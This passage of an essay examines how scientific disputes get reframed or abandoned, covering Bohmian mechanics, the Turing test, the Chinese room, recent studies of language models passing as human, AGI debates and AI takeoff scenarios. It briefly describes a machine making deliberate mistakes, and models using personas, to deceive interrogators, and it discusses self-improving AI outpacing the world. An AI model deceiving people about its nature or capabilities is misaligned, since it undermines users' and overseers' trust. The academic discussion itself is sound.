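*v* = (ħ/*m*) × (rate at which the wave's phase changes with distance)

where ħ is a constant and *m* is the particle's mass. Inside the barrier the wave dies away without any change of phase, so according to the Twente team Bohm's particles should be at rest there. The clock gave them a definite speed instead.

Supporters of Bohm's theory replied that the clock does not measure what Bohm meant by speed. The most important objection, in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025), is that the researchers calculated the speed from how the photons were spread over the two channels, and Bohm's theory predicts exactly the same spread as ordinary quantum mechanics. The experiment could therefore contradict Bohm only if it also contradicted quantum mechanics. Ye (2025) argues similarly in *The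 measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay* that the number describes how quickly the wave fades with distance, not how fast anything moves.

Physics World's *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* (2026) reports a further objection from Aurélien Drezet and two colleagues. The Twente team could photograph the light only because some of it escaped from the apparatus, and Drezet claims that including this loss explains everything in Bohm's terms. Klaers answers that his group measured the leakage and found it made no significant difference. In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025), the Twente team also stresses that its method gives the Bohmian speed correctly outside the barrier, and sees no reason why the method should stop measuring speed inside.

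That is a fair question about which quantity should be called speed, but it is not evidence that Bohm's theory makes a false prediction. The critics are right on the main issue. The argument over leakage matters less because both sides would analyze the leakage with the same wave equation.

### What physicists believe now

The surveys show how little agreement this work has produced. *Nature* sent its questions to over 15,000 authors of recent work on quantum mechanics, and to people attending a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland. It received 1,101 replies, a response rate of at most about 7 percent. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 online poll by the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* that drew 1,675 replies in six weeks.

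| Preferred account | *Nature* survey (%) | American Physical Society survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36 | 35.7 |
| The state as information | 17 | 9.2 (QBism only) |
| Many worlds (Everett) | 15 | 11.0 |
| Bohm | 7 | 5.8 |
| Collapse theories | 4 | 6.5 |

Neither sample was random, and CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) suggests that physicists with no interest in the subject may be underrepresented. *Physics Magazine*'s broader poll somewhat supports this, since 13.4 percent of its respondents had no opinion, more than chose many worlds. *Nature* also corrected its survey, which had wrongly grouped many worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories. *Physics Magazine* listed consistent histories separately, and 5.2 percent chose it.

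The matching figures for Copenhagen show less agreement than they appear to, because the name covers different beliefs. *Physics Magazine* defined it as the view that the wave collapses when someone measures an object. Among Copenhagen supporters in the *Nature* survey, 29 percent thought the wave represents something real, and 63 percent thought it is only information about likely results. Support for Copenhagen was lowest, at 20 percent, among people who had researched the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics.

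Only 24 percent of *Nature*'s respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or merely useful. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that when asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both of two slits, 31 percent answered yes, 14 percent answered no, and 48 percent called the question meaningless. Yet 86 percent valued attempts to interpret the theory, and 58 percent expected experiments to help decide between interpretations. CERN Courier's breakdown by career stage shows a similar spread of views in every generation, so physicists are unlikely to agree just because the older ones retire.

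Physicists returned to the question because Bell had found a way to test part of it, and they kept working on it because the answers turned out to be useful. They have since ruled out local hidden variables, apart from the superdeterministic kind, and are nearing a verdict on the simplest collapse theories. But the Copenhagen view, Bohm's theory and Everett's have all survived.

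## How Turing replaced the question whether machines can think

On the first page of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) openly replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Fields usually reframe questions more gradually. Computers have since passed for people in typed conversations, but researchers still disagree about whether machines think.

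### The imitation game

Turing thought that anyone answering the original question would first have to define "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from how people commonly use the words, the answer would come from something like a Gallup poll. He called that absurd and described a game instead.

In Turing's game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. In a later passage of his paper, a man plays the woman's part. Most people now read the game as a contest between a machine and a human, each trying to seem human.

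Typing hides the machine's voice and appearance, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but he later wrote that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

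He also limited "machine" to digital computers. With enough storage, enough speed and the right program, any of them can imitate any other. Turing could therefore ask whether a single computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play the game well. His question was about possible computers, so a failure by an existing one could not settle it.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

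Turing called the question meaningless and also predicted that people would come to agree on the answer. These claims are consistent if he believed that "think" had no settled meaning for machines in 1950 and that people would gradually give it one.

### A definition, a sign or a change of subject?

Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that he did not want to define thinking, and he had introduced his imitation game "instead of attempting such a definition". He did call the game "our criterion for 'thinking'", however, and the philosopher Ned Block credits him with an influential behaviorist definition of intelligence, one that relies only on what a system does.

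Defining thinking as success in the game would also imply that a machine that fails does not think, and Turing didn't believe that. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he would be too slow at arithmetic. A machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail to pass for a person. Turing said this objection would not matter if a machine succeeded.

Turing's test can be read as treating success as a sufficient sign of thought, while failure proves nothing. His answer to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson supports this reading. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of its own feelings. Turing imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its choice of words. When asked why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, it answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Turing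 thought that if the machine kept answering this well, Jefferson would stop dismissing its answers as mere signals. He argued that anyone who still demanded proof of feeling could not be sure that other people think either, and that in practice everyone adopts the "polite convention" that they do.

Turing's statement that he would "replace" the question is also good evidence that he meant to change the subject. Yet he conceded that he could not abandon the original question altogether, because some people would reject the substitute. He went on to answer nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. In 1952 he described the new question as different from the old one but "near enough for our present purposes".

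Turing seems to have deliberately replaced the question of whether machines can think, while still treating success in the imitation game as strong evidence that a machine can think. The interpretation that he was defining thinking as success in the game has the least support and is the easiest to refute.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the characters in the book by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself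 produce understanding.

Many critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Critics have a good answer to Searle's argument. The man can't say in English what a Chinese story was about, but he produces the right answer when asked in Chinese. His honest report that he understands nothing covers only what he can express in English, so it is poor evidence about whatever is producing the Chinese. This objection blocks Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

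Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its words to things. Searle answered that signals from a camera would only give the man more symbols to shuffle. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as biological machines, but he believed thought depends on what brains do physically and not on the program alone. He credited apes and dogs with mental states partly because they are made of similar stuff to people. One commentator objected at the time that this was a weak basis for such an important conclusion.

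### Block's lookup table

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a simpler machine. Only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into an hour. Programmers pick out and store all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines typed so far, and so on.

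This machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He thought Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent, but a machine that only looks up other people's sentences could not.

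Nobody could build the table. If the interrogator typed just 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, the number of possible sequences would be

1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

Even if only one sequence in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the lookup machine would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine's size doesn't affect Block's argument, because a machine that is possible in principle is enough to refute a definition. But the size matters a great deal if the imitation game is a source of evidence, because any real machine that passes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

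The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that once it is clear that an unintelligent system could give the right answers, its size is an open question, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe. But he assumes that language models are unintelligent. Block's example doesn't establish that, because the programmers in it wrote every reply in advance, whereas a language model can compose sentences that nobody wrote for it.

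Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the example for another reason in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but thinks the fault is in its use of language, not its internal processes. If so, a behaviorist could accept Block's verdict on the machine without looking inside it.

### Machines that passed

For decades no program passed a standard version of the test. In earlier three-person tests of language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen reported that language models had passed such a test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in March 2025.

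The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Some models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were given some background information and told only that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human.

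For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out key words. If someone mentions being afraid of their father, it might ask what else comes to mind about him. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students (%) | Online participants (%) | Both groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
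| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing, so the models with personas did pass. Interrogators even chose GPT-4.5 more often than the real person.

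Turing's prediction required only that interrogators be wrong 30 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that figure overall even without personas, about 25 years later than he expected. ELIZA came within three points of it among online participants, so it was not a demanding standard. Turing originally proposed comparing how often a machine fooled interrogators with how often a man imitating a woman did. If men succeeded in 40 percent of games, a machine would need 40 percent to match them. Jones and Bergen did not measure how well men imitate women, so their study doesn't answer the question in quite its original form.

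LLaMa-3.1-405B also used more storage than Turing predicted. Its 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, or 6,500 times his estimate. A smaller program might have been enough, but even this one is far too small to hold Block's table.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that short, restricted conversations show only that AI can be optimized for a very simple version of the test. Jones and Bergen partly answered this by repeating their experiment with 15-minute games. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa with the persona in 56 percent, and ELIZA in 17 percent.

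Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail because the models were trained on less Finnish than English. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They asked a model to write its own instructions and told it to match the length of the human's answers. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

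With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges who do somewhat better than chance, and the experiment had no weak program like ELIZA to check their ability. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right only twice. The model in Finland also wrote itself a successful persona, which bears on Bergen's suggestion, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires.

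In early 2026, speech was still harder to fake than typed conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging recorded dialogues were correct about 73 percent of the time. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his test, so this doesn't contradict the results from typed conversations.

### What the interrogators asked

Most interrogators didn't press as hard as Turing's examiner did about the sonnet, which makes passing the test weaker evidence of thought. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent included small talk and only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a respondent was human.

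Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure humanlikeness more than intelligence. Weak reasoning would have exposed a machine in 1950, but now knowing too much can expose one. GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than some people did. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

The models had to do more than avoid obvious mistakes, since each competed directly with a person. Segersven and Henttonen add that fluent conversation takes more competence than critics who dismiss it as "surface mimicry" allow. They propose using the test to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. This would reframe Turing's question a second time and leave the question of whether machines can think to other kinds of evidence.

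### Does AI already have general intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They meant general intelligence, or competence across many kinds of mental task. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

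Chen and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to standards they don't apply to people. People also make errors and have false memories. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. Models mostly wait for someone to give them a task, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.

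Like Turing, they point out that people judge one another by behavior, without looking inside anyone's head. Maudlin replies that people also know that the other person has a human brain and, usually, no hidden help. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but would look more closely after learning that the shop sells imitations. Maudlin is right that this background knowledge is evidence and not just bias. But although it is a reason to examine the machine more closely, it doesn't show what the examination will find.

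In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say the term originally required flexible, reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behavior. In one comparison, models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident answers where people withheld judgment because there was little evidence.

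That example supports their case about reliability better than their case about hidden processes, because giving a confident answer is a difference in behavior that a more careful test could detect. They also played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques applied to sometimes obscure problems. That part of their reply is out of date, since they wrote it before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved several famous open conjectures.

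The two sides also mean different things by "general intelligence". Chen and colleagues began by defining it as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, finds it puzzling that they then dismiss tasks involving the body as a human-centered requirement. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from general intelligence to AGI, and suggests that the main problem is their question, because intelligence is a tangle of related abilities and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

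If that is right, part of the dispute is about what the word "intelligent" means. Researchers could agree about every ability a model has and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. But they don't yet agree about the abilities either. The label can also have practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, independent experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

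### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that people must say what intelligence is as well as how they could detect it. Turing had tried to make progress on detecting thinking without settling what it is. Searle's objection was about that unsettled question, which has returned with language models.

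Chen and colleagues say that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Ali Hasan, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that this conflicts with Searle's argument, which they don't address. The man in Searle's thought experiment could give correct predictions in Chinese without knowing what they were about. Asking more or harder questions won't settle this disagreement, because Searle granted from the start that the answers could be perfect.

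Studying how the models work might help, at least for those who share Block's view that the process matters. But the linguist Leon Bergen, who coauthored the *Nature* article, concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Block also gave a clear example of a process that lacks intelligence but had no full account of what kind of process intelligence requires.

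Consciousness is a further question, since a machine might solve problems without feeling anything. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before studying the game. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued from conversations with the company's model LaMDA that it was a person. On one reading of his later work, Block takes nearly the opposite position, that only beings with the kind of electrochemical signaling found in evolved brains can be credited with minds. His 1981 paper set a much looser condition, which ruled out only the lookup table and machines like it.

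### Did people change how they use "think"?

A Gallup poll would be a sensible way to test Turing's prediction about language, even though it may be an absurd way to find out whether machines think. Pollsters would need to ask the same question over many years and separate casual uses of "think" from serious ones. AI companies now offer models with a "thinking" mode, for example, and someone can use that phrase without believing the model has thoughts.

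Turing predicted that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This had not come true by 2026, at least among researchers and philosophers. Chen and colleagues devoted much of their article to answering objections in advance, and *Nature* later published a reply from Quattrociocchi and his coauthors that rejected the article's conclusion.

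## How to tell a dissolved question from an abandoned one

Researchers may stop asking a question because nothing is left to answer, or because they gave up on it. Either way the papers stop, so the silence alone doesn't show which happened. Four tests help:

- *Elimination*: do the sides still disagree when they may not use the disputed word?
- *Translation*: can each side restate the other's claims in its own terms without losing a prediction or a cause?
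- *Observation*: would any possible observation still divide them?
- *Return*: did the question revive when a new instrument or a new use for the answer appeared?

### Barring the disputed word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its back, because he is always in front of it. People who separate these two meanings of "go round" have nothing left to argue about.

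Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a method that works even when nobody can define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, they stop using that word too and try again. When the question has the form "What is X?", they can call one side's definition X₁ and the other's X₂, and ask whether they disagree about either.

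Suppose one biologist says that the gene is the unit of selection and another says that the individual deer is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull distinguished in 1980 between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, which do well or badly as wholes in their surroundings. The two biologists can agree that genes are replicators and deer are interactors, in which case their dispute was verbal. Lloyd (2008) recounts that Robert Brandon later suggested using "units of selection" for the question about replicators and "levels of selection" for the question about interactors.

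V. C. Wynne-Edwards and George Williams disagreed about more than words. Wynne-Edwards believed that birds limit their breeding because populations that failed to do so had starved. He could have said this without mentioning units of selection, and Williams would still have looked for a simpler explanation. Chalmers includes "What is group selection?" in a list of questions prone to verbal disputes, but he insists that a dispute can be verbal for one pair of people and not for another.

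Sometimes a question has to be split more than once. Richard Dawkins asked what an adaptation is "for the good of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* points out that this wording still contains two questions, what benefits from selection and what has the adaptation.

Arguments over whether a trait is "innate" may also be partly verbal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* considers five explanations of why they persist. One is that scientists disagree about whether people acquire certain mental traits through special-purpose learning mechanisms. That disagreement could continue even if scientists stopped using the word "innate".

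Elimination can make a real dispute look verbal when the language has no other words for stating it. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers could not state a moral disagreement without it. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English, but "conscious" may be such a word, which would matter for whether machines think. Elimination can also make a verbal dispute look real. Two astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may really disagree about how far to respect tradition, but that is still a disagreement about how to use the word "planet".

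Critics can also be too quick to call a dispute merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who says this of a philosophical debate takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. Some verbal disputes also matter a great deal, for example when a contract or a law contains the disputed word.

### Translation, observation and return

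The formula *F* = 1.8*C* + 32 converts any Celsius temperature to Fahrenheit without losing information, so nobody needs to find out which scale is right. Scientific theories seldom translate so completely. A biologist can restate a kin selection model as a group selection model and get the same number of births, but the new version may describe the causes wrongly. Einstein's theory reproduces every prediction of Lorentz's but has no counterpart to the frame that Lorentz took to be at rest.

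A translation can therefore seem to settle more than it does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) cites the gene's-eye view, which describes all evolution as the spread of genes. Selection among organisms and selection among groups both fit that description, so adopting it doesn't show which of them took place. The lack of a translation is weak evidence too, since biologists argued about group selection for years before George Price's equation provided one.

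The observation test depends on which experiments people have thought of so far. In 1950 physicists knew of no experiment that could count against local hidden variables, and in 1964 John Bell showed that one was possible. Even a permanent lack of evidence does not dissolve a question. For example, Bohm's theory and Everett's contradict each other about how many outcomes a measurement has, whether or not anyone can ever check.

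When a question returns, that suggests something was left to answer, but people may be using an old phrase for a new question. The Routledge Encyclopedia reports that work on major evolutionary transitions, in which free-living units combined into larger ones, revived the discussion of levels of selection and subtly changed it. A dissolved question can also return if the mistake behind it is tempting enough, which is why people still ask what percentage of someone's intelligence is genetic.

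### The seven disputes compared

| Original question | Disagreement left without the disputed word | Can each side restate the other's claims? | Could an observation divide them? | Ending | What replaced it | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the ether that carries light move? | Is one frame really at rest? | Predictions yes, the frame at rest no | Yes for an ether wind, no for Lorentz against Einstein | Reframing | Which laws hold for all observers? | Tests for a preferred frame |
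| Can psychologists explain behavior without the mind? | What does an animal store when it learns? | Partly | Yes, between particular theories of learning | Gradual loss of interest, with exhaustion over latent learning | How do people and animals use information? | Hull's and Tolman's ideas, as two kinds of learning program |
| Can anyone build self-replicating nanomachines, and could they run wild? | How many reactions can a machine control by position? | No | Yes, a working replicator | Loss of interest | Are nanoparticles toxic? | Control of reactions by position, but hardly the fear of runaway machines |
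| How much of a trait comes from nature and how much from nurture? | What would a different upbringing change? | Partly, since they classify interactions differently | Yes for a population, no for one person | Reframing, with the question about one person dissolved | How much of the variance is genetic? | The size of heritability, with DNA as evidence |
| Do traits spread by helping groups or by helping relatives? | Does the success of groups cause the change? | Predictions yes, causes not always | Not by counting births, but sometimes by experimenting on the trait | Reframing, after a proof of equivalence | Which description is more useful? | Arguments about causes, from 2010 |
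| What does quantum mechanics imply about the world? | Does a measurement have one outcome or several? | Predictions yes, what exists no | Yes for local hidden variables and collapse theories, no for Bohm against Everett | Loss of interest | How to calculate with the theory | The original question, after Bell's theorem |
| Can machines think? | What can they do, how do they do it, and do they feel anything? | Abilities yes, understanding no | Yes about abilities, perhaps not about understanding | Reframing | Can a computer pass for a person in conversation? | The original question, with language models |

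None of the seven disputes dissolved completely. The questions that dissolved most clearly were narrower ones within them, such as how many centimeters of one person's height come from genes, or whether rats are by nature place learners or turn learners. In both cases, someone identified the false assumption behind the question.

The clearest case of an abandoned question is whether replicators could multiply out of control. An experiment could in principle bear on it, and nobody has shown that the question is confused. Whether Lorentz's frame at rest exists is harder to classify, because people can still disagree about it even though no observation can reveal the frame. Someone who thinks evidence must be able to bear on any real question will call this one dissolved, and physicists were able to leave it without deciding.

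### When leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. That would be a kind of exhaustion, since none of the opponents would have to change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences.

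"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. The team took every paper from the last five years of each researcher's life that listed them as last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. For each paper, a program gathered others with similar titles, abstracts and keywords, which produced 3,076 small subfields. The team compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive, and left the dead scientists' own papers out of the count.

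The comparison matters because most of these subfields were past their peak. Suppose the subfields affected by the death and the comparison subfields each published 10 papers a year beforehand, and five years later the affected subfields published 7.6 and the comparison subfields 7. This would count as an increase of nearly 9 percent in the study, even though output had fallen in both groups.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the two changes roughly combine to

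0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ +5.4 percent

The study's direct estimate of the total change was 5.2 percent, but its margin of error includes zero. The mix of authors changed much more clearly than the amount of work.

Most of the additional papers came from established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The number of papers that later ranked among the most cited 1 percent for their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders away, since only three had recently sat on the main government funding panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase tended to be smaller where the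 dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions, although that comparison is less certain.

These results suggest that a dispute can look exhausted only because no one else is willing to join it. They don't show that the newcomers overturned the dead scientists' views. Azoulay and colleagues checked how later papers cited the new work and found little sign that it displaced what came before. They also didn't choose subfields for being in dispute or measure what anyone believed. Earlier studies had found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory. The results may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where a few large teams control the equipment.

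### A check from chemistry

Chemists lost interest in the long dispute over the 2-norbornyl cation, a short-lived, positively charged ion of carbon and hydrogen, while the leading skeptic was still arguing. Two versions of a starting compound, exo and endo, react to give the same product, but the exo version reacts much faster. In 1949 Saul Winstein proposed that the ion formed along the way is "non-classical", with one pair of electrons spread over three carbon atoms, and that these electrons help the exo version react. From the early 1960s Herbert Brown, the skeptic, argued that there were two ordinary ions rapidly changing into each other, and that crowding between atoms explained the difference in speed.

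By the 1980s most chemists had sided with Winstein, largely because of George Olah's measurements with nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. Brown still disagreed. Goodwin, in *Resolving a Controversy*, notes that much of the new evidence came from other conditions and did not bear directly on the reaction Brown and Winstein had argued about, though it did show that non-classical ions were plausible in many settings. In Goodwin's words, chemists got past the dispute by "draining it of its significance". Brown could still defend his view of the original reaction, but little else depended on it.

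Direct evidence came in 2013. According to Chemistry World, at least six groups had failed to obtain a crystal structure of the ion. *Crystal Structure Determination of the Nonclassical 2-Norbornyl Cation* explains that the ions in the crystal keep rearranging above 86 kelvin. The researchers cooled and warmed the crystal repeatedly until the ions settled into order, and X-rays at 40 kelvin then showed Winstein's structure.

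The four tests would have classified this dispute correctly in 1985. Without the term "non-classical", chemists could still disagree about whether there was one ion or two. Neither account translated into the other, and data from a good enough crystal would support one of them. The question was real, and better equipment eventually answered it directly.

Most chemists had already accepted an answer on good evidence before 2013, so their silence did not mean they had abandoned the question. The science writer Peplow thinks the debate ended once enough chemists had made up their minds, and that no single result decided it. Chemists did abandon Brown's narrower argument about reaction speeds. Paul von Ragué Schleyer, who helped to obtain the crystal structure, told Chemistry World that Brown might have dismissed the structure as evidence about solids, and that many of Brown's arguments about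 the reaction in solution remain unanswered.

### When leaving a question is reasonable

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it keeps making new predictions and whether experiments confirm some of them. He called it progressive if so and degenerating if not. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, adds a neutral category for programmes that nobody can currently evaluate. A stagnant programme meets four criteria:

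- It has gone without experimental progress for so long that its own researchers see a problem.
- No rival programme is doing better.
- The obstacle is outside the theory, such as the cost or the limits of equipment.
- The question is still important enough to justify the effort.

Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. Today's particle colliders reach energies of about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, while some proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵. A planned successor might reach 10⁵ in about forty years. If each later machine also took forty years and raised the energy tenfold, physicists would need eleven machines and 440 years to reach 10¹⁵.

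On this account, researchers have good reason to leave when a rival is making progress, when the theory's predictions have failed, or when the problem rests on a mistake. If all they lack is equipment, some should carry on or wait. Branahl suggests that governments might delay an expensive collider until the field shows signs of progress, which is different from declaring the question closed.

The criteria are hard to apply to an ongoing dispute. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked why, under Lakatos's scheme, researchers should not always wait a little longer, and Branahl sets no time limit either. Critics of particle physics deny that equipment is the only obstacle, because they think some of the puzzles are not real problems. Branahl counts funding and active researchers as signs of importance, so a programme could count as important partly because it is fashionable.

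The criteria help separate a researcher's decision to set a question aside from a field's. After the Second World War, a young physicist had good reason to avoid working on the meaning of quantum mechanics, since no known experiment could favor one account over another. That didn't justify journals in discouraging the few who kept working on it. The obstacle turned out to be a missing idea, which Bell supplied without new equipment.

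## Disputes about AI risk that have already been reformulated

The main disputes about AI risk are still going on, so nobody can classify them by how they ended, but the questions have already changed. Researchers used to argue about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, whether machines would pursue goals their makers did not want, and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near enough to deserve attention ahead of the harm AI does now. They have since turned to questions they can answer by measurement, which cover only part of the original disagreement.

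### Sudden or gradual takeoff

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated what would happen once AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky expected a sudden "takeoff", in which an AI would use each improvement to itself to make the next one. He thought a single project might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, but across the whole economy. He thought innovation comes from many small improvements that companies copy and trade, so no project would get far ahead.

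In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

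Christiano's definition turned the dispute into a question about which of two events comes first. The definition doesn't address whether one project would pull ahead, since economic output could double in a year with one company in the lead or with a hundred. It also provides little warning, because an AI might become dangerous before it had raised output much.

Researchers now mostly study an earlier step, how much AI speeds up research on AI. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each doubling of AI's abilities makes research *k* times as fast, but that the next doubling takes *m* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *m*/*k* times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *m*/*k* is ½, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

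12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months

In practice some physical limit would stop the process. If *m*/*k* is 1.25, the doublings take 12, 15 and then nearly 19 months, so progress slows.

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the last few tasks it cannot do. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 90 percent of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

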